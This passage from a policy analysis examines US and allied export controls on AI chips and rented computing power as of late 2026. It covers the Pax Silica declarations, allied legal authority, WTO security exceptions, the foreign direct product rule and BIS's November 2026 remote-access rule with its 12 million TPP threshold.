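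The group then grew quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* records ten more signatories at a second summit on 25 June 2026. The European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined that month, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). India, Qatar and the UAE were also participating by November.

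Digital Policy Alert files the founding declaration under export licensing requirements, which is misleading because the declaration doesn't require anyone to license a sale. Its participants only recognised that reliable supply chains matter to their economic security and encouraged partnerships in areas such as computing, semiconductors and minerals.

On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the full text, published by Tulsa Today, the signatories declare a "common understanding" that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential, and call this "a shared endeavor".

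The declaration's closest passage to export controls reaffirms "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" means that each government keeps whatever controls it already has. The declaration contains no product list, no licensing policy and no request that members tell one another about sales they have refused. CoCom was also informal, but its members agreed on what they would not sell.

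The declaration's definition of sensitive technologies is broad enough to cover chips, chipmaking machines and probably model weights. It includes goods, software and knowledge whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. But the declaration doesn't define who counts as hostile, and it never names China, so two signatories could disagree about whether a sale to a Chinese cloud company was a threat without either breaking the declaration. The signatories also didn't settle on one name for the technology, and a footnote explains that for some participants, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence.

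The signatories did resolve to set up working groups. The declaration leaves their subjects open, but the accompanying announcement proposes five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation across the AI "stack", from materials and chips to software
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last three could eventually lead to something closer to a control, such as a shared list of suspicious buyers or a common standard for checking customers. For now, neither declaration requires anyone to impose controls.

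The second text also has fewer signatories than the first. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week. That expectation came from Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica. There appears to be no public confirmation that any of the four has signed. The Dutch government was campaigning against the MATCH Act at the same time, though no public evidence connects that campaign to the agreement.

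### Partners that still need a licence

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that named Singapore as an unacceptable diversion risk. Only American-owned buyers in Singapore are exempt from the new licence requirement.

Sources disagree on whether the UAE's licence requirement is new. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) calls it new and notes an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. A&O Shearman treats it as part of the return to the older regional controls. The older rules support that reading, since the UAE was on the list of countries that needed a licence in October 2023. BIS had issued a separate rule in July 2026 giving the UAE more favourable treatment, and the November rule seems to preserve a licence requirement for chips within that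 arrangement. Unlike Singapore's requirement, the UAE's was therefore not a new sign of distrust.

The nine partners that signed alongside the United States have received quite different treatment:

| Partner | Tier under the AI Diffusion Rule | Country-wide chip licence since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | Top | None |
| India | Middle | None |
| Israel | Middle | None, but new limits on its chip designers |
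| Qatar | Middle | Yes, with a presumption of approval |
| UAE | Middle | Yes, with a presumption of approval and an exception for preapproved entities |
| Singapore | Middle | Yes, case by case, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers |

Under the November rule, factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer counts as "authorized". Holland & Knight points out that Israeli companies cannot qualify as authorised, so those without BIS approval faced immediate disruption. Taiwanese designers can qualify, although Taiwan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

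Washington evidently does not trust a country with chips just because it has signed a Pax Silica declaration. The UAE got better terms than Singapore despite joining the group later, which suggests that its separate dealings with Washington mattered more than membership. BIS also seems to trust a company's American ownership more than a partner government's ability to police its own market.

Officials may still want a country such as Singapore in the group, because so much trade passes through it that its cooperation matters. The licence requirement also gives the United States something to bargain with. According to The National Law Review, officials reviewing applications for the five countries will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Singapore could therefore improve its companies' chances of getting licences by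 doing more of what the declaration leaves voluntary.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warns that countries tolerating evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, new chip licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. BIS makes no exception for members of Pax Silica.

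## What gives these controls legal force?

Without a treaty, a coalition can restrict only what each member's own laws allow its government to restrict, and those laws differ widely. International trade agreements generally forbid export restrictions except for security reasons, and other rules of international law limit how far one state may regulate what people do in another.

### What each government can control on its own

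In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department broad power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of anything under US jurisdiction. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review, so the department can issue rules quickly and companies have trouble challenging them in court. Lawyers still dispute whether the act covers rented computing power, and controls on model weights raise free-speech objections.

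*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), published by the think tank CSIS, compares these powers with those of US allies. Allen and Goldston found that allies can generally add items to their control lists without waiting for a body such as Wassenaar. Allies have much less power over particular buyers, uses and services, and none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The table shows the main differences. It also covers some later changes and the United Kingdom, which the CSIS comparison left out.

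| Government | Items that no multilateral regime lists | Uses of unlisted items | Services | Foreign-made goods abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Weapons, advanced chipmaking, some data-centre uses | Yes, including Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories | Yes |
| European Union | Since 2025, with member states' backing | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, cyber-surveillance | Mainly weapons-related | No |
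| Netherlands | Yes | As in EU law | Mainly weapons-related | No |
| Japan | Yes | Mainly weapons-related | Weapons of mass destruction | No |
| South Korea | Since 2024, if other states coordinate | Mainly weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction | Only under other laws | Promised in its trade deal with the US |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses | Mainly weapons-related | No |

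Japan relies on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which lets the government require a licence for exports it believes would obstruct international peace and security. Japan used that power for its 2023 list of chipmaking equipment. But the act gives the government little control over Japanese companies that move production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Allen and Goldston cite a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal, and Japan had no foreign direct product rule to stop it.

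Until 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act only allowed controls that followed the consensus lists of the four main export-control regimes. An amendment that August added "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". South Korea can now probably adopt a list that a small group of states agrees on, though the wording gives it a weaker basis for acting first. A separate law bars companies from exporting 76 "national core technologies" without a ministry's approval. Officials have used that law to block transfers to China that threatened Korean competitiveness, even when the transfers had no link to weapons.

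Taiwan is unusual among US partners because its export law singles out China, though only for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. In June 2025, it also added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted foreign companies. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had found that no ally had publicly restricted such firms in this way. However, Taiwan's export law does not cover services. According to a Taiwanese research institute cited by Allen and Goldston, the Chinese company Bitmain hired engineers to work on controlled AI chips remotely from Taiwan.

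The United Kingdom has made its own control lists under the Export Control Act 2002 since leaving the EU. In 2022 it extended its military end-use controls to China. The act also lets ministers regulate some of what British nationals do abroad, but they have mostly used this power against arms dealing and weapons of mass destruction.

Weak legal powers explain only part of the gap between American and allied controls. Japan and the Netherlands already had the authority they used in 2023, so they could have acted earlier. Allen and Goldston attribute the delay to political reluctance, poor American diplomacy, or both.

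### The EU's common list and its national lists

The EU shares control of exports with its member states because it is responsible for trade policy, while each state remains responsible for its own national security. Under the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821), exporters in every member state need a licence for the items listed in Annex I. National authorities, not the EU, decide whether to grant the licence, and they also investigate and prosecute violations.

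Article 9 lets a member state control items outside Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government cited this article when it restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) records that 19 of the 27 member states have reported measures under Article 9, though some of these only authorise the government to impose controls later. Germany's list, one of the most detailed, includes etching machines, quantum computers and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors.

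National lists create a problem inside a single market, because a company can usually move goods from one member state to another without a licence and export them from there. Article 10 partly remedies this by letting a member state require a licence for an item on another member's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains, but Dutch officials can't compel another state to do so.

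Since the CSIS comparison, the EU has begun to put some of these items on the common list. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, in November 2025 the EU added, for the first time, items that the multilateral regimes had not agreed on. *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, from ESU at the University of Liège, explains that the regimes had not reached unanimity on these items but EU member states had endorsed them. A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. *Check your material master*, from the software company AEB, lists its additions, which include equipment for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, for cleaning wafers and for depositing certain metals, as well as additional integrated circuits.

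The Commission made these changes using a power to amend Annex I. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) says it used this power partly to reflect member states' commitments to control additional items uniformly. The Commission still needs political support from those states, and Parliament or the Council can object within two months. The changes did not alter licensing, so the EU can make a Dutch company apply for a licence but can't make Dutch officials refuse it. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a wider evaluation of the regulation to identify its shortcomings.

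### Why weapons laws fit AI poorly

Most allied export laws grew out of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They are strongest when officials can link a sale to a weapon. For example, Article 4 of the EU regulation covers unlisted goods if they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, to military use in a country under an arms embargo, or to illegally exported military items.

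A data centre in Shanghai that trains a general-purpose model fits none of these categories well. Its owner may use the same chips to train a translation system one month and a model that finds security holes the next. The owner may not know, when it buys the chips, what the model will be able to do. An exporter of centrifuge parts can judge much more easily how a buyer will use them, since the parts have few plausible uses.

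The military clause in Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation probably doesn't cover China. The clause applies to countries under an arms embargo, which the regulation defines by reference to formal decisions. The EU's embargo on China rests instead on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they would need sanctions to restrict exports to a particular country, and EU sanctions require unanimity.

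The United States faced a similar difficulty with services. BIS had traditionally restricted Americans' work abroad when it supported weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 it said that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" such support and therefore needed a licence. American allies do not accept this reasoning. They treat advanced chipmaking as separate from supporting such weapons, so their service controls don't cover it.

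This accounts for much of the gap in allied controls on servicing. Germany's entry for gate-all-around technology excludes tool maintenance. The Netherlands prohibits technical assistance for certain weapons and missiles, but that does not cover an engineer who repairs a lithography machine in an ordinary chip factory. The Dutch government can still limit repairs that need controlled parts or software by refusing to license those items, but it has little power over advice alone. It reportedly declined to renew one of ASML's servicing licences.

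### Do the controls breach trade law?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another, including through export licences, except by duties, taxes or other charges. In 1988 a GATT panel applied it to Japan, which had pressed its companies not to sell semiconductors abroad below cost. The panel found that even informal government guidance could breach Article XI if it effectively limited exports. It also objected to delays of up to three months in granting export licences.

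The current chip controls almost certainly breach Article XI unless an exception applies. The Dutch and Japanese rules are restrictions under this article even though they don't name China, because officials can refuse a licence. Their neutral wording is more useful against a claim under Article I, which forbids discrimination between members.

The United States would defend its controls under Article XXI. This allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in three situations:

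- the action relates to nuclear materials
- it relates to arms, or to other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment
- the member takes it in wartime or another "emergency in international relations"

The closest precedent dates from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licensing aimed at the Soviet bloc. The GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. For decades afterward, many governments assumed that each state could judge for itself whether GATT's security exception applied.

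In *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, Ukraine complained to the WTO that Russia was restricting the passage of Ukrainian goods to Central Asia. Russia, supported by the United States, argued that the WTO panel had no power to review a security measure. In 2019 the panel rejected that argument and decided that it could determine for itself whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency broadly enough to include armed conflict, heightened tension and general instability around a state.

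The panel gave Russia much more freedom in choosing how to respond. A state must explain its security interests in good faith, and its measures must be plausibly connected to them, but a panel will not ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Russia won the case because its relations with Ukraine after 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

Later panels have mostly followed this approach, but defending states have fared worse. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible connection between that emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. The United States lost four cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, as CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* recounts. The panels did not think a worldwide glut of metal was grave enough to count as an emergency. The same month, in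 a case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, another panel held that an emergency requires a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states.

On that standard, the United States would struggle to show an emergency in October 2022, when it was still trading heavily with China. It might do better to argue that the chips indirectly supply China's military, but its controls also cover ordinary Chinese businesses, and a panel would have to decide how indirect the supply can be. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." China could cite such statements as evidence that the controls had a commercial aim.

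Services come under a separate agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its Article XIV *bis* contains almost the same security exception, including the emergency clause, and members are supposed to inform the WTO when they use it. States may rarely need the exception for exports of services, because GATS has no general counterpart to GATT Article XI. GATS mainly protects foreign companies that sell services into a member's market. A Chinese company that can't rent American chips would have a harder case because it is a customer.

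### China's complaint

China requested consultations over the US chip controls on 12 December 2022 (case DS615). According to *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative, China alleged breaches of several GATT articles, including those banning discrimination and export restrictions. It also cited the agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property.

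The case has barely moved since. In January 2026 USTR still described it as pending, and the last step it listed was the United States' February 2023 reply to requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the talks. In its reply to Taiwan, USTR reserved its position that WTO dispute settlement is not the place to review national security issues. China could have requested a panel 60 days after requesting consultations, but USTR listed no panel. China may have decided that winning would be worth little. It may also want to avoid a narrow reading of the security exception, since it now uses export controls heavily itself.

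A WTO ruling against the United States would have little effect because the United States could appeal. A panel report does not become binding while an appeal is under way, and the WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough judges to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. An appeal therefore suspends a case indefinitely. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that China had also appealed when no judges were available, in a dispute over US duties on solar products.

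Allies that follow the American lead run more legal risk at the WTO than the United States does. The EU and Japan have joined China and other WTO members in an arrangement that sends appeals to arbitration, while the United States has stayed out. If China challenged the Dutch or Japanese equipment controls, it could therefore get a final ruling. A ruling against the controls would oblige the Dutch or Japanese government to change its regulation, but would not itself cancel it. If the government refused, China could seek permission to retaliate against its trade.

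### How far can one state's law reach?

Much of the coalition's power over companies outside the United States comes from the foreign direct product rule, a rule many lawyers consider an overreach. International law usually allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens do elsewhere. It sometimes also allows a state to regulate foreigners' conduct abroad, if it causes serious harm at home or threatens the state's security.

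American controls on what US citizens do in Chinese factories rest on nationality, a widely accepted basis for jurisdiction. The foreign direct product rule can apply even when the manufacturer, the factory and the customer are all foreign. The American argument is that a manufacturer who chooses US technology accepts the conditions attached to it, and that the United States may protect itself from dangerous uses of its inventions. The rule also closes a gap that, according to Allen and Goldston, let Chinese firms obtain controlled equipment and parts from US companies through foreign partners before October 2022.

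Critics reply that technology doesn't remain subject to its country of origin's laws wherever it goes. America's allies made this argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. It extended US export controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that international law did not let a state control people abroad just because they possessed goods or technology that originated there.

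A Dutch court agreed with the objection in a case against Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company that had refused to deliver seismic equipment intended for the Soviet Union. The court found that the company was Dutch because it had been set up under Dutch law, and that the United States had no accepted ground for regulating the sale. It ordered the company to deliver the equipment. The United States withdrew the pipeline controls that November.

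The American link to a product can now be even weaker. Under the December 2024 rules, a single US-origin chip in a chipmaking machine is enough to bring the machine under US jurisdiction. Allen and Goldston explain that a chip counts as US-origin if American machines helped to make it, which covers nearly every chip in the world. The security argument is stronger than it was for the pipeline, because advanced chips have clearer military uses. But a state that could regulate any product containing a chip would have jurisdiction over most of modern manufacturing.

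No international court has ruled on the foreign direct product rule. In practice, companies obey it because they need American suppliers, customers or banks. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with US controls. US officials can't search a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's permission, but they can cut the factory off from the American tools and software it needs.

### China's legal countermeasures

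China objects to this use of American law and has built a similar system. In February 2019 its leader, Xi Jinping, called for faster work on laws that apply outside China. The 2020 Export Control Law allows officials to restrict unlisted goods whose use could endanger China's "national security or national interests", a far broader test than the weapons clauses in allied laws. Regulations in 2024 added a list of restricted foreign buyers and gave officials powers to control Chinese goods after they reach another country.

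China first used these powers mainly on minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it announced controls on some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It also claimed control over certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. In November 2025 China suspended the measures for a year as part of a trade truce, before the provisions on foreign-made goods had taken effect.

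Other Chinese laws penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 bars organisations from carrying out or assisting with discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and allows those harmed to sue in Chinese courts. Rules issued by the Commerce Ministry the same year let it forbid compliance with certain foreign laws. The regulations of April 2026 strengthened that power.

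If a Dutch toolmaker stops servicing a Chinese factory on American orders, the factory could sue it in China. If the toolmaker continues, BIS could cut off its American components. The toolmaker would be somewhat safer if the order came from the Dutch government, because a state has an undisputed right to control exports from its own territory. Allies therefore have a reason to adopt national controls even when the foreign direct product rule already covers the same goods. National controls would not remove the risk entirely, since Chinese officials could still call a Dutch restriction discriminatory.

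### What a declaration changes in law

Signing a non-binding declaration, such as Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, gives a government no powers that its legislature has withheld. A company can't use the declaration as a defence in a Chinese court, and it would not protect companies from competition law if they agreed among themselves to refuse a customer. A government can also leave without breaching a treaty.

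A declaration can still have legal effects if domestic law allows it. Under South Korea's 2024 amendment, an agreement among a few states might count as the "cooperation" that authorises a new control. The EU has gone further by turning its members' political commitments into law. The Wassenaar lists do not bind anyone directly, but Annex I implements them through the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), a regulation that is "directly applicable in all Member States". The items that only EU members endorsed gained legal force in the same way.

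A joint statement could also serve as evidence in a trade dispute. Panels expect a state to explain the security interests behind a measure, and a statement made before the dispute would help show that the government had not invented those interests afterwards. The statement would need to be specific. The San Francisco Declaration would do little to justify a restriction on China, since it doesn't name the country.

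The EU's 1989 declaration on arms sales to China has a similar weakness. It doesn't specify which military goods it covers, and member states have interpreted it differently for more than three decades.

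## How can computing power rented over a network be controlled?

Export law developed around things that move, such as machines, files and technical drawings. A company that rents computing power sends data and instructions to a data centre, where chips do the calculations, and then downloads the results. For almost 18 years, BIS took the view that the data centre's operator was not exporting anything by providing this service.

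### Why renting was not an export

BIS took this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing and kept to it in opinions in 2011 and 2014. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS saw no export even when foreign customers used commercial or dual-use software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download the software and didn't receive any code, software key or controlled technology.

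That made sense for customers who wanted to run a website or store files. It is harder to defend for AI, because developers want chips only to perform calculations, and a rented chip performs the same calculations as one they own.

Renting became more attractive after October 2022, when BIS blocked sales of advanced chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of those chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Megaspeed International of Singapore rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Import figures don't separate rental from smuggling, because a chip that stays in Malaysia to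 serve Chinese customers and one that is later smuggled out both count as Malaysian imports.

### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal's main legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency, and it did not rely on export law. It covered foreign resellers of American cloud services (Baker Botts, *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*). Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

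Under the proposal, officials would have learned who was renting computing power, but a Chinese company that gave its real name could have kept renting. The proposal also would not have covered a Malaysian company that rented out its own chips. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version.

BIS also issued guidance. When it added model weights to the control list in January 2025, it told American cloud providers to watch for foreign companies that used a US subsidiary to train advanced models (Faegre Drinker, 2025). BIS presumably worried that the subsidiary would send the finished weights to its parent. In May 2025, it warned chip sellers that they might need a licence if they knew a foreign cloud provider would train models for Chinese companies for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. It also advised them to look more closely at data centres larger than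 10 megawatts. These warnings did not cover ordinary commercial training for Chinese companies.

A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China instead used a licence condition, which requires the recipient to screen its own customers and prevent remote access by prohibited parties (Federal Register, 2026). This gives BIS some influence over rented computing power, but only where a new sale needs a licence.

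The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had lobbied for the bill, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

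### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued a rule on remote access without the bill. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

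The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip or a server that contains one. That person needs a licence if they know the hardware is going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, another Country Group D:5 country or Macau. As with direct sales, this includes those companies' subsidiaries abroad.

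BIS will consider applications for Chinese companies to rent chips case by case, but it still presumes denial for most direct sales to those companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent chips than to buy them. BIS has not said what would count for or against an application.

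The rule blocks several ways around the threshold. An operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between two sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid it either. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

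The rule also covers customers who act for someone else. Suppose a Singaporean start-up rents 2,000 H100s in Germany to train a model for a company in Hangzhou. The start-up isn't Chinese, but the data centre is providing computing power "for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that the rule covers customers who provide models to such companies, as well as those who train models for them. On its face, that could include a European developer that trains a model for general sale and has one Chinese buyer.

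Before they ship, sellers have to ask whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. The National Law Review reports that BIS included this question to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. Because the question covers control as well as ownership, a company registered in Singapore could attract scrutiny if its managers took instructions from Shanghai.

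Under the EAR, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. If a data centre withholds information about its customers and the seller ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The data centre's secrecy therefore doesn't protect the seller. But even honest data centres may have trouble providing this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that their existing contracts may not entitle them to find out.

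### After the chips arrive

A data centre operator could buy chips to serve European customers and decide a year later to rent them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as an in-country transfer even though the chips don't move, so the operator needs a licence before renting them to the Chinese company. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export, and foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must also warn the recipient in writing that a later change of use will need one.

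Data centres that provided this much computing power to restricted companies before the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to a data centre that applies in time but does not get a licence.

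The exception for commercial recommender systems covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A system that also writes product descriptions would not qualify. BIS considers recommender systems less of a security threat than other AI systems. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power the customer will get and what checks the supplier made. Katten found an apparent contradiction, because BIS says in its introduction to the rule that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence.

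### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The regulatory formula for a single chip is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits.

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP when it provides 758 H100s to restricted companies, or about 95 standard servers of eight chips each. According to the National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would be enough, or 223 B300s.

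To estimate how much training this allows, assume that the chips work with 16-bit numbers and achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, since chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data:

- Maximum speed: 12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
- Speed at 40 per cent: 3 × 10^17 operations per second.
- Total over 90 days (7.8 million seconds): about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

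Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is nearly nine times as much. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or more than 200 times as much, to train Grok 4, which came out in 2025. A run of that size would take around 50 years at the threshold.

A cluster at the threshold could train smaller models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the cluster could perform in about four months. V3 was close to the best American models when it came out, but it was two years old by late 2026.

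A Chinese company that stays below the threshold at one data centre therefore has little chance of training a leading model there from scratch. It could still adapt an existing model or run one for its customers. It might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. If it connected the chips into one system, the sites might count as linked, but each provider would see only its own share. If it used the chips at each site separately to answer users' requests, the sites probably wouldn't count as linked.

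TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for an hour exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second could perform about 6,000 times as many operations. A limit on total operations would fit the risk of training more closely, but a seller can't know that total before it ships the chips, whereas it can ask how many chips each customer will have.

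### The older majority-user test

BIS also says that an older rule already covered some renting. Since October 2023, section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. In November 2026, BIS said that this phrase had always included chips sent on the entity's behalf, although many companies had understood it to mean sales to the entity. BIS considers chips to be sent on an entity's behalf if the entity paid for them or would remotely use more than half of the data centre's computing power.

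The new test is based on the amount of computing power a customer uses, rather than its share of a data centre, as in the older test. A data centre with 500 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company, provides about 7.9 million TPP. This is below the new threshold, but the supplier needed a licence under BIS's reading of the older rule. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s rents 1,000 of them to the same company, the 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold, but the company's 1 per cent share was too small to require a licence under that reading.

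BIS has told companies to report themselves if they breached the older requirement. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre projects "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's May 2025 guidance, which did not say that chips for a majority Chinese user had needed a licence since 2023.

The May 2026 guidance that let data centres keep using their existing chips offered only limited reassurance. It covered "bona fide operators of data centers", without defining the term, and applied only until further notice (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). Operators' other activities also had to comply with the EAR. Under BIS's later reading, an operator that had obtained its chips mainly to serve a Chinese company might fail that condition.

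### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's authority is in doubt because the Export Control Reform Act covers exports and transfers of items, while the new rule, as WilmerHale reads it, also regulates a service that companies outside the United States provide. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act strengthens the objection, since BIS wanted Congress to give it a power that it now claims to have had all along.

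The argument for the rule is that it governs what people do with American hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls it a "logical extension of existing controls", since companies already needed a licence to supply the same chips to the same Chinese customers. If BIS can require a licence for a chip that will help design a missile, it can arguably do the same for a chip that will serve a Chinese AI company. The licensing duty falls on whoever supplies or holds the chip, not on the Chinese customer who rents it. BIS could also have supported the bill to remove legal doubt, rather than because it thought it lacked authority.

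This defence is strongest for new sales, where an item moves from one country to another. It is weaker when a data centre takes on a new Chinese customer, although the EAR already counted a change of use as a transfer. It is weakest for data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule took effect. They may not be importing anything or changing how they use their chips, which leaves only the service to regulate. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these data centres would breach by continuing without a licence.

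That may not matter much in practice, because BIS can make it hard for a data centre to buy more chips. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to apply for a licence even if its lawyers think the requirement is invalid. Therefore the courts may not settle the question soon, especially as Congress has limited their power to review export rules.

### What a provider can know about its customers

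The rule's effect depends on what cloud providers can find out about their customers. A provider knows who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips it has assigned to each account and for how long. It can also measure electricity use and network traffic. A large training run tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, while the load on a service that answers users' questions often rises and falls with demand. These patterns can help a provider guess what a customer is doing, but they don't reveal whose model it is or who will receive it.

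Some providers can see even less, because a customer may rent whole servers and install its own software, or encrypt its data so that the provider can't read it. If a reseller rents the chips and divides them among its own clients, the provider may know only the reseller's name. More intrusive checks would worry legitimate customers, who don't want a cloud company to inspect their data or trade secrets.

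Katten recommends that operators combine technical records with contracts. They should check who owns and controls each customer, ask what it will use the chips for, and add up what each group of related customers rents across linked sites. Contracts should prohibit resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers and cut off those that break the terms. These measures should catch careless customers and give the operator evidence if BIS asks questions. A customer that uses a front company and lies about its purpose would be much harder to detect.

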